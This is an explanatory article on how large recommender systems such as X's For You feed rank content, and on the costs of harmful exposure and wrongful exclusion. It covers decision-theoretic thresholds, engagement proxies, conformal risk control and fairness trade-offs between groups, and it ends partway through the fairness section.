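# The safety and error costs of large-scale recommendation systems

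## What recommendation systems decide and how they do it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, adverts, products, jobs or people, for a particular user. Recommender systems fill the home screens of social networks and video apps, pick the adverts that run between posts, and sort the applicants a recruiter sees on a hiring site. Companies build them because there are far too many items for anyone to look through. *TGR* (2026), a paper by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes how one service there may choose among hundreds of millions of items, with only tens of milliseconds for each stage of the choice.

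No large model could examine every item in that time, so for about a decade the industry has used a cascade of steps. A fast, rough method retrieves a few hundred or thousand candidates. Slower, more accurate models then score them, filters remove what the user should not see, and a final step sets the order. The models are deep neural networks, which companies train mostly on engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as watching, liking, replying and sharing.

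X, the social network formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. The current series of releases began in January 2026 under the name of xAI, which makes the Grok language models. A fuller version followed in May and a much larger one in August.

### One request to X's feed

When a user opens X, the "For You" feed appears by default. To fill it, a server first fetches the user's recent engagement and the list of accounts the user follows, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation that accompanies the May code.

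Two sources then supply candidates. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the user follows. A model called Phoenix searches the rest of X. One half of Phoenix turns the user's features and history into a long list of numbers (an embedding), and the other half does the same for every post. For each post, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products (a dot product). The posts with the largest totals become candidates.

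A first set of filters removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has written or already seen, and posts excluded by the user's blocks or muted keywords. The remaining posts go to Phoenix's ranking model, which xAI adapted from its Grok-1 model. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. For each post, the model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions. Most signal interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author or lingering on the post. The four rejections are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

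The system combines these probabilities into one ranking score, the number by which it orders the candidates:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Actions that signal interest have positive weights, and rejections have negative ones. The May code included the formula but not the weights, which X published in August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, lists some of these weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

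In an invented example, the model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, which gives a score of 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or about 0.077. For post B it predicts 4%, 3% and 0.03%, which gives 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.0702, or about 0.100. Post B is placed higher in the feed, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. The formula also gives friendly and furious replies the same weight.

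Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so the claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is wrong. The report weight is large because reports are rare, and a tiny probability needs a large multiplier to affect the result. The company can change the weights at will. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, records that the weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5 in the August figures.

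The system then adjusts the summed scores. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one account cannot take over the feed. Posts by accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The system then picks the top 50 posts and runs a last filter for spam, violence, gore and deleted material. It shows only 35 posts, so the other 15 are spares for any the filter removes. It adds adverts last, and may reorder the posts again to keep an advert away from content the advertiser would dislike.

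### What the published code leaves out

The Hans-Bredow-Institut (Leibniz-HBI), a media research institute in Hamburg, criticized X's January release in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, pointing out that X had withheld the training data, the final model and, apparently, the weights. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, added that publishing more code would not reveal preferences the model learns in training. Programmers used to write preferences into the software as rules that an outsider could read. Now a model can learn from past likes and replies to favor posts that provoke people, without any rule for this in the code.

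Later releases filled some of the gaps. The May update added a small trained model that outsiders can run and a module for placing adverts. The January release had no advertising code, although Elon Musk had promised it (PPC Land, 2026). The August release supplied the weights and much of the filter code, which resolves the institute's complaint about weights. Its complaint about the model still holds if *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August code, is accurate. The inventory lists the live model's trained values, the prompts for the AI that classifies posts, the advert auction and several filter cut-offs as still missing.

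The most careful study of such gaps, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), covers X's older code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* examined the 2025 repository, about 615,000 lines, and traced each decision in the finished timeline back to the component that produced it. It found 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The count does not apply to the 2026 code, which has a different design. But Bekavac and Mayer also caution that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs, and this applies to any release. Even complete code would not reveal what the system showed to whom, since that depends on the users' data.

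### How companies choose between versions

Engineers at a large platform constantly propose changes to the models, weights and filters, and they usually test a change on old data first. The standard method is to hide each user's most recent session, have the new model recommend items, and count how many of the items the user watched or liked in that session are among its recommendations. Because the user could only watch what the old system had offered, a new model scores higher when it picks the same items as the old one, and it gets no credit for a better video that the old system hadn't offered.

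The company therefore decides whether to launch the new version by running an A/B test, a randomised experiment on live users. It assigns some users or devices at random to the new version, leaves others on the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2027), a paper by engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives a typical example. The company's old model retrieved candidate videos with a single component. The new one added three specialised components, which look for videos that the user will watch for long, videos that the user will share, and new videos with little history. For seven days, Kuaishou ran the new version on 7.32% of the devices that use Kwai, its app in Brazil, and the old one on 14.64%, with the same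 ranking stages afterwards. With the new version, time in the app per device was 0.37% higher, the number of users who came back a week later was 0.19% higher, the number of devices that posted a comment was 0.52% higher, and the measure for new videos was 2.09% higher.

For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, 0.37% is about 13 seconds. Only an experiment on a very large number of devices can detect such a small effect, and the great strength of company testing is that it can reach that scale. Its main weakness is the choice of outcomes. Wang and colleagues report 11 (time spent, three measures of return, six kinds of interaction, and the exposure of new videos), none of which concerns harm, complaints or regret. Kuaishou may well track such things elsewhere, and Tencent installs new models behind its existing safety filters. But *TGR* also highlights gains of the same kind, such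 as 3.57% more clicks per video shown and 1.71% more advertising revenue. An average can also rise while a small group of users fares much worse, and a week-long test may miss harm that builds up slowly.

### Consequential recommendations and two kinds of error

Most recommendations matter little. A dull video wastes a few seconds of its viewer's time. A recommendation is consequential if it can affect a person's health, safety, money, livelihood or political information. Politics is included because a feed can shift its users' political attitudes, according to a Nature Asia (2026) report of an experiment on X. For example, a video app selects what a depressed teenager sees next at one in the morning. An advertising system determines whether a pensioner sees a fraudulent investment offer, and a similar system determines which people learn that a warehouse or a hospital is hiring. A hiring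 site ranks 400 applicants for a recruiter who will read perhaps the first 30.

A recommendation system can make two kinds of error. Harmful exposure means showing a user an item that the system should not have shown them. Wrongful exclusion means withholding or demoting an item or a person that the user should have seen.

| Recommendation | Harmful exposure | Wrongful exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager's video feed | A video that encourages self-harm | Hiding a video about recovering from self-harm |
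| Investment advert | The scam reaches the pensioner | The platform blocks an honest firm's advert |
| Job advert | A fake vacancy reaches a jobseeker | A qualified nurse never sees the hospital's vacancy |
| Ranked applicants | An unsuitable applicant near the top | A suitable applicant in place 350 |

A filter for harmful items estimates the probability that each item is harmful and removes the item if the estimate exceeds a threshold. It can make two kinds of error. Missing a harmful item is a false negative and results in harmful exposure, while removing a harmless item is a false positive and results in wrongful exclusion. For a given model, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It lets 100 harmful posts through and removes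 1,980 harmless ones, more than twice the number of harmful posts it removes (900). Whether that result is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

X filters posts more strictly for people who don't follow the author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a post faces 26 more checks when X recommends it to these strangers than when it goes to followers, and some of the filters for strangers deliberately accept more false alarms to catch more spam. This is reasonable because followers have asked for the author's posts and lose something when one is removed, while strangers won't know it's missing. But the author still loses those potential readers when a filter removes a post by mistake.

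Ranking can cause both errors even when no filter acts. If a feed has 35 places, users don't see the post ranked 36th, just as they wouldn't see a deleted one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described how platforms increasingly demote borderline posts silently where they would once have removed them. Because the demotion is silent, authors don't get the notice that would let them appeal a removal.

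### Error by what standard?

Most people can agree after the fact on whether a spam filter classified a message correctly, but a feed has no single correct selection to check against. Thousands of different selections might have suited the same user on the same evening, and the user reacts only to the one that appeared. Anyone who calls a recommendation an error is therefore applying a standard and needs to state what it is.

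Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed "mistakes outrage for interest". If a model predicts that a user will reply angrily and the user does, the prediction is correct. The feed is mistaken only when judged by what its users would want on reflection, which is one standard among several.

Whether a recommendation is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. A system might recommend a video about living on 800 calories a day to a sixteen-year-old who has already watched a dozen like it. As a prediction of what the teenager will watch, the recommendation is excellent, because they will probably watch to the end. It may still be an error by the standard of what the teenager would want on reflection, but finding that out requires asking, and people do not always know or admit what they would prefer. The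 platform's rules might forbid promoting eating disorders but allow diet advice, so a moderator would have to decide which category the video falls into. Those rules are the easiest standard to apply at scale, though the company writes them and can change them.

The law is a standard that the company does not control, but it differs between countries and often does not address individual videos. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to minors and to public health. Bekavac and Mayer note that it explicitly names the design of recommender systems as a factor, but the duty applies to the system as a whole. The remaining standard is welfare, meaning whether the teenager ends up better or worse off. Many people consider it the most important standard, but it is the hardest to apply. Nobody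 can observe how the same teenager would have fared without the video, so researchers can only compare groups.

An item can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a system may show a job advert mostly to men because men have clicked on similar adverts more often. The prediction may be accurate and the advert may break no platform rule, but showing it this way may still be unlawful discrimination. The standards can also differ in whether they apply to single items or to sequences of items. A diet video that is harmless by every standard on its own may be harmful as the thirteenth in a row. X's ranking model scores each candidate independently of the others, which makes the scores stable and lets the system reuse them, but leaves the make-up of the whole feed to later adjustments.

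## Decision theory: what a wrong recommendation costs

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as harmful, someone has to choose the threshold above which a filter removes an item. Decision theory sets this threshold by comparing how bad it is to remove a harmless item with how bad it is to leave a harmful one.

### The cheapest threshold

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FN the cost of harmful exposure (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of wrongful exclusion (a false positive). Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system removes the item, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. If it shows the item, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Removal is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to

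p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If showing a harmful item costs as much as removing a harmless one, the system should remove items that are more likely than not to be harmful. If showing a harmful item costs nine times as much, the system should remove any item with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, even though most items just above that threshold are harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general threshold for cases where correct decisions also have costs or benefits.

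One of Elkan's examples is a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%. In the same way, a platform should remove adverts for risky investments on weaker evidence than it would need to remove adverts for phone cases.

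The costs also differ between users. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, joined film ratings and fan-fiction likes to content warnings from online communities. Films with blood or gore had lower ratings on average, but a sample of 1,000 users split about 57 to 43 over whether they rated such films higher or lower than others. Among 1,000 fan-fiction readers, 72.6% engaged more with works labelled as pornography. Hiding those works from everyone would be a wrongful exclusion for many of these readers, while showing them to everyone would ignore the readers who rely on the warnings. Because the data come from people who chose what to watch or read, they can't be used to measure how much an unwilling viewer would lose.

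The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the items a model rates at 10% must be harmful. Engineers often train a filter on a sample with a far higher share of harmful items than the platform has, which inflates its estimates. Elkan gives a correction that holds if the harmful items in the sample resemble the harmful items on the platform, and the harmless items resemble the harmless ones. If half the training items are harmful but only 0.05% of the platform's items are, an estimate of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.45%. Some models rank items correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. For these, Elkan recommends testing different thresholds on real data to find the best one.

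The costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan points to a published dataset of German loan applicants whose cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But the bank lends nothing and earns nothing in either case, so its cash flow is the same. A platform makes a similar mistake if it counts the fees it loses by blocking an honest advert but leaves out the fees it keeps by running a scam.

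The formula also treats each item separately, so it can't account for any added harm from showing a thirteenth diet video in a row. It allows only showing or removing an item, so it leaves out demotion, which falls between the two.

### Rare harm and false alarms

A hypothetical platform gets 10 billion views a day, of which 0.05% go to harmful items. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful views and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

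| Views per day | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.5 million | 0.5 million | 5 million |
| Harmless | 99.95 million | 9,895.05 million | 9,995 million |

The filter misses 500,000 harmful views and blocks about 100 million harmless ones. Only about 4.3% of the views it blocks are harmful, because harmless views outnumber harmful ones by almost 2,000 to one. Catching every harmful view would raise this share only to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 31%.

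The filter may still be worth running. It prevents 4.5 million harmful exposures but causes 99.95 million wrongful exclusions, so it does more good than harm if a harmful exposure is more than about 22 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. Many people would accept that ratio for videos that encourage self-harm, but fewer would for mildly misleading headlines.

A filter that passes this test can still be too strict. The 4.3% is an average over everything the filter blocks, and items near the threshold are less likely than that to be harmful. If a harmful exposure is 30 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the filter should block an item only if its probability of being harmful is above 1/31, or about 3.2%.

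### When the company counts only its own losses

The best threshold depends heavily on whose costs go into the formula. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an advert earns a platform $40 in fees. If the advert is a scam, its victims lose $890 and the platform spends $50 on complaints and legal costs, which leaves the platform $10 worse off than if it had removed the advert. If the advert is honest, removing it costs the platform the $40 in fees and the advertiser $60 in lost profit.

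If we count the costs to everyone except the scammer, wrongly removing an advert costs $100 and showing a scam costs $900, so the platform should remove adverts with more than a 10% chance of being scams. If we count only the costs to the platform, they are $40 and $10, and the threshold rises to 80%.

If complaints and legal costs fall to $30, the platform gains $10 from each scam it runs. It would then make the most money by removing nothing, even adverts it knows to be scams. This violates Elkan's "reasonableness" condition, that a wrong decision must cost more than the right one. Fines and departing users raise the platform's own cost of showing harmful adverts, which lowers its threshold for removing them.

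We can also use the formula to work out the cost ratio that a given threshold implies. Meta reportedly bans advertisers only when it is at least 95% certain of fraud. That rule minimises total cost only if banning an honest advertiser costs 19 times as much as tolerating a fraudulent one.

### Engagement as a proxy for what users want

A company can set every threshold well and still serve its users badly if its ranking score rewards the wrong thing. Most ranking scores add up predicted engagement, on the assumption that people engage with what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when that assumption fails, using a hypothetical platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a host whose party guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty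 bowl whether refilling it would please the guest or make things worse.

In their model, a user views items one after another, and two "selves" share control. An impulsive self reacts to the item on screen. A reflective self considers the visit as a whole, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it remains interested.
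- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- m is the probability, after each item, that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While the reflective self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Once it has had enough, the user can't leave until the impulsive self also loses interest. That takes another m/(1 − m) items on average, and each wastes time worth W. Adding the two phases gives

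engagement = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero. With invented values of v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | m | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
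| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Beyond that point | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In one example, a user views five items both when the content stays interesting for longer and when it is merely more moreish (harder to stop consuming), but benefits ten times as much from the interesting content. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish the two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only the moreishness, engagement peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. The platform sees engagement rise steadily up to that point, and then the user abruptly quits.

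Apart from moreishness, engagement and benefit can also diverge when content holds a user for longer but gives less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

In this model, optimising for engagement can also serve users well. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish (hard to put down) and all of it has roughly equal value, the most engaging content is close to the best for the user. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, and if moreishness and enjoyment rise together strongly enough, users do best with a moderate amount of both.

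A company can look for signs of which situation it is in by surveying users after a visit and checking whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length, or by suggesting a break and seeing whether people leave. It can also count how many users come back, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. By this reasoning, the rise in returning users in Kuaishou's test is better evidence of benefit than the larger rise in time spent.

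That conclusion depends on users being able to forecast how much good a visit will do them. The forecast stops the net benefit from falling below zero. Someone who underestimates the pull of a feed may keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off, and the company would count each return as a success. The model also draws every item from the same distribution and gives users no habits, so it cannot represent rabbit holes. Siding with the reflective self is a value judgement, since some people would endorse an unplanned evening of celebrity gossip.

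There is evidence that learning from behavior benefits people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings brought shoppers substantial but uneven gains over a common list of bestsellers. They measured consumer surplus, the benefit buyers receive beyond the price they pay. Economists usually infer this from choices, so the result partly assumes that choices reveal what people want. This assumption is easier to accept for a purchase, which people can think over, than for a video that starts by itself.

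Watch time seems to be a weaker guide to unwanted videos. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied a month of viewing by 7,601 Kuaishou users who had given negative feedback on at least one video. The proportion of each video that people watched was distributed in much the same way for videos they reported as for the rest. A system that maximises watch time therefore won't reliably avoid videos that users object to.

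### The most active users count most

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a conflict within one person. Engagement can also misrepresent an audience, because some people click "like" far more readily than others. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models this effect and tests the model on people.

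The model has a list of ten news articles about the same event, with stances from extreme left to extreme right. Users arrive one at a time, click on an article and may then like or share it. A click adds one point to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds a bonus that the platform chooses. The next user sees the articles in order of popularity. With no personalisation, everyone's actions count towards one list. With full personalisation, left, centre and right users each have a list that depends only on their own group's actions.

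D'Ignazi and colleagues showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of articles to find realistic values for the users' behavior. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to attract a click, and people tended to choose articles that matched their stance. About half of the users with extreme views said they would like or share the article they had read, compared with 30–40% of the others.

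That difference is enough to skew the ranking. With a bonus of 100 points, an average visit by an extreme-left user adds about 51 points (1 + 0.5 × 100), while a visit by someone nearer the center adds between 31 and 41. Articles that appeal to extreme users rise in the ranking, and less extreme users then click on them more because they are near the top.

In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as they clicked. Some lists had no bonus or personalisation, and others had a bonus of 100 and full personalisation. With the bonus and personalisation, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. For right-leaning users, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly.

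The experiment changed the bonus and the personalisation together, so it can't separate their effects. The simulations could, and they showed a stronger effect from personalisation. The experiment also compared extremes, a bonus of 100 and no bonus, and it used hypothetical likes and only controversial topics. Average extremism rose in all four topics, but not significantly for climate change. Each topic and design had only three separate lists, and the statistical tests depend on treating clicks within a list, or blocks of them, as separate observations. The experiment measured clicks, so it can't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

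Adding up likes gives extra weight to the people who like things most often, so even sincere likes are a poor guide to what the whole audience wants. A defender of engagement could reply that users got the articles they chose, but that is a reasonable answer only for the users who like those articles.

### Capping the rate of unwanted recommendations

A company that can't put a price on each error can't use the threshold formula. It can instead choose a tolerable rate of unwanted recommendations and look for a filter setting that achieves it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee:

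1. Choose a target rate α, such as 5%.
2. Set aside n past cases on which the model did not train. For each case, work out the loss at every level of strictness. For a list of videos, the loss could be the share that the user flagged as unwanted.
3. Choose the least strict setting for which n/(n + 1) × (average loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α, where B is the largest possible loss (1 for a share).
4. Use that setting for new cases.

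The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The term B/(n + 1) is a safety margin that allows for the worst possible loss on that case. With a 5% target and 99 past cases, their average loss must be no more than 4.04%. With 999 cases, the limit rises to 4.9%.

The guarantee requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The loss must also never rise as the filter becomes stricter. Unlike the threshold formula, the guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be calibrated.

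De Toni and colleagues applied the method to Kuaishou data covering 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than 3 million viewings. They recommended lists of 20 videos and measured the share that users had flagged. One version of their filter only removed videos that scored below the threshold. The other also replaced them with videos the user had already watched without flagging.

Removal and replacement both met their targets on the test data. Removal often went further than necessary, shortening the lists and sharply reducing ranking quality. Replacement preserved more of that quality, but both versions lost new videos that users would have wanted. The only way to reach a target of zero was to remove or replace everything. De Toni and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a list of four videos in which the unwanted one has the highest score, so any threshold that removes it also removes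 the other three.

Replacement also failed when any previously watched, unflagged video could fill a gap. The rate of unwanted videos exceeded the target because people sometimes flag a video only on the second viewing. Accepting only videos that the user had spent some time watching brought the rate back within the target. Watch time helped identify safe repeats, even though it was a weak predictor of which videos users would report.

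### When the guarantee fails

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee is an average over both the past cases and the new one. A 5% average can mean 1% for nine users in ten and 41% for the tenth. De Toni and colleagues found that people who make many reports had a disproportionate influence on the common threshold, which could make the filter stricter than other people needed.

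The method also controls only the loss that someone chose to measure. More than 95% of the Kuaishou users flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the videos they saw. A harmful video that holds a teenager's attention counts as a success if the teenager never flags it.

The share of flagged videos also doesn't always fall as the filter becomes stricter. In De Toni and colleagues' four-video example, a threshold just high enough to remove the three good videos leaves only the unwanted one, so the share rises from 25% to 100%, even though they argue that removing videos can't raise it. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when losses can rise in this way, the original method may miss its target by almost any amount. One repair is to assign each setting the highest loss found at that setting or any stricter one, but this makes the filter more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic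 Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers another, with guarantees that depend on how little the chosen setting changes when one case is added or removed.

Exchangeability is harder to ensure on a live platform. Tastes and topics change, and people who post scams adapt to the filter. The filter can also change users' behavior, since they can't develop a taste for videos they never see. *First, do no harm* (2026), a paper on suicide-related content in feeds, cites a mathematical result that fixed penalties on problematic content can fail, or increase long-term harm, when users' preferences change. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that a closely related guarantee can approximately hold under such feedback if the company retrains its model until the model and its users' behavior stabilize. A platform that constantly gains new videos and users may never reach that point.

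Tests on language models suggest that a fixed setting can fail badly on new data. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the standard method and an adaptive variant missed their target in 14 of 16 transfers to new data. A monitor that withheld output whenever it couldn't certify the risk missed none, but it needed to know whether the withheld outputs were good or bad. The paper proves that no method can keep the guarantee under arbitrary changes in the data if it gets feedback only on the outputs it releases. Recommender systems face the same problem, because users can flag only the videos they see. To keep such a guarantee, a platform would also have to check the videos it withholds.

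## Models of who bears the errors

Prevalence, the share of all views that go to harmful items, can be low even when a few users see many of those items. Suppose that a million users each see 1,000 items a week and prevalence is 0.1%, which makes a million harmful views. If these are spread evenly, each user sees one harmful item. At the same prevalence, they could all fall on 1% of users, in which case each of those 10,000 people would see 100 harmful items, a tenth of their feed, and everyone else would see none.

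Whether the concentrated case is worse depends on how harm adds up. If every harmful view does the same damage, the two cases are equally bad. If the damage to a person grows with the square of the number of views, as it might for videos that make self-harm seem normal, the concentrated case is 100 times as bad. The concentrated case could also be less bad, since someone who has seen 50 copies of the same scam advert may lose little by seeing another. A company could show which case applies by publishing the share of users with more than ten harmful views a week, which is zero in the even case and 1% in the concentrated one.

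Researchers need records from real users to learn which pattern a platform has, but they can use formal models to explain why errors would fall unevenly even if nobody intended it.

### Learning from the majority

Recommender systems predict what a user will like based partly on the behavior of similar users, a method called collaborative filtering. It works poorly for people who resemble few other users, and Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, proved a theorem about how poorly it can work for them.

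The model starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, filled with numbers for how much each user likes each item. No platform can learn every number, so the system approximates the table with a few patterns of taste. Each pattern has a weight (a singular value), which is larger when more people share the pattern or feel strongly about it. The system keeps the patterns whose weight exceeds a threshold and discards the rest. A platform that can learn more about its users has a lower threshold.

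The theorem applies when the majority and the minority like entirely different items, every majority pattern outweighs every minority pattern, and the limit lies between the two sets of weights. Every majority user then gets their favorite item, and every minority user gets a popular item worth nothing to them.

For example, suppose that eight users rate a popular video 1 and a niche video 0, while two users rate them the other way round. The majority's pattern has a weight of √8, or about 2.83, and the minority's has a weight of √2, or about 1.41. A system with a limit of 2 keeps only the majority's pattern. Its estimates for the two minority users are then zero for both videos, and it breaks the tie by recommending the popular one. All ten users are therefore recommended the video that only 80% of them prefer.

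"Minority" here means people with unusual tastes, whether or not they belong to a minority in any other sense. These users can also lose more than in the theorem, where the wrong item is just worthless. Popular diet videos, for example, could harm someone recovering from an eating disorder. The people who make niche items lose too, because the system doesn't show their work to the audience that wants it.

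Real tastes overlap, and a system with a limit below 1.41 would have served everyone in the example. Fedorova and colleagues therefore also ran a test on data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep virtual bookshelves. They trained a small language model to pick, from four young-adult books, the two that a user had put on their shelf. At least one pick was right for 98.8% of 21,310 test users, but random picks would achieve this 83% of the time.

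The average also hid some very poor results. Fedorova and colleagues selected ten authors whom the model rarely recommended correctly, and offered their readers a choice that included books by popular authors. For two of the ten, the model picked the author's book for only one of the 15 readers who had shelved it, although random picks would have included it half the time. Because the test used only authors on whom the model already did badly, each with just 10 to 26 readers, it can't show how common such failures are.

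Users can sometimes fix the problem themselves. Fedorova and colleagues proved that, under further conditions, majority users can get a niche item recommended by pretending to like it moderately, without making their own recommendations worse. In the Goodreads test, the researchers altered the data as if 80% of the readers of popular books had shelved one of the neglected books and interacted with the neglected authors' earlier work. The retrained model recommended each author's book to at least 90% of the readers who wanted it, and overall accuracy barely changed. However, few neglected groups could persuade that many other users to take part.

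### Noisy signals of taste

Unreliable clicks and likes can also hurt a minority. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a system whose only objective is to please its users. Some users prefer niche content and the rest mainstream content. The system receives a noisy signal of each user's preference and recommends whatever that user is more likely to want.

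Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users prefer niche content and that the signal is wrong for 20% of each group. The signal then labels 80 niche users and 180 mainstream users as niche. Most of these 260 users prefer mainstream content, so the system recommends it to everybody. This pleases 90% of users, whereas following the signal would please only 80%. But it pleases none of the niche users, even though the signal identified 80 of them correctly. The system begins to recommend niche content only when the signal's error rate falls below 10%.

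With normally distributed noise, the loss is more gradual. Haupt proves that niche users fare worse as the noise grows. If the two tastes lie at 0 and 1 on a scale and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 46% of niche users and 98% of mainstream users get what they prefer.

Noise does not always favor the majority, however. Haupt proves that if the signal is more accurate for one group than for the other, niche content can receive any share of recommendations from zero to twice the niche users' share of the population. To reach the upper limit in the example, the signal would have to flag all 100 niche users and 100 of the 900 mainstream users. A flagged user is then equally likely to belong to either group. If the system recommends niche content to all 200 flagged users, every niche user is satisfied and one in nine mainstream users is not.

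Haupt also states that when the noise is symmetric between the groups, niche content's share of recommendations can never exceed niche users' share of all users. This is too strong, and one inequality in the proof is reversed. If 100 of 1,000 users prefer niche content and the signal is wrong for 5% of each group, it flags 95 niche users and 45 mainstream users as niche. Niche content is the better guess for all 140, so it receives 14% of recommendations, more than the niche users' 10% share. The claim does hold for bell-curve noise of equal size in both groups.

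### Unequal error rates between groups

Fairness has no universal definition, as Rampisela (2025) notes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, so whether a system treats groups fairly depends on what one compares. Fairness to users usually means serving them equally well, while fairness to items, or to the people behind them, usually concerns how much exposure they get. Some plausible definitions cannot be satisfied together.

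Suppose that a platform bans advertisers whom its model considers fraudulent, and that fraud is more common among new advertisers than among established ones.

| | New advertisers | Established advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent | 200 | 50 |
| Fraudulent and banned | 160 | 40 |
| Honest and banned | 40 | 10 |
| Share of bans that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of fraudsters caught | 80% | 80% |
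| Share of honest advertisers banned | 5% | 1.05% |

A ban is equally reliable in both groups, and a fraudster is equally likely to be caught in either. Yet an honest new advertiser is almost five times as likely to suffer a wrongful exclusion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that this follows from an identity. If p is the share of a group that is fraudulent (its base rate), then

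share of honest advertisers banned = p/(1 − p) × (share of bans that are wrong)/(share of bans that are correct) × (share of fraudsters caught)

If p differs between two groups, at least one of the other quantities must also differ, unless the model never bans an honest advertiser or never catches a fraudster. The platform could lower the wrongful-ban rate for new advertisers to 1.05% and keep 80% of its bans correct, but it would then catch about 34 of the 200 fraudsters instead of 160.

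Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who also devised the model of moreish content, proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, fraudsters have the same average score in both groups, and honest advertisers also have the same average score in both groups.

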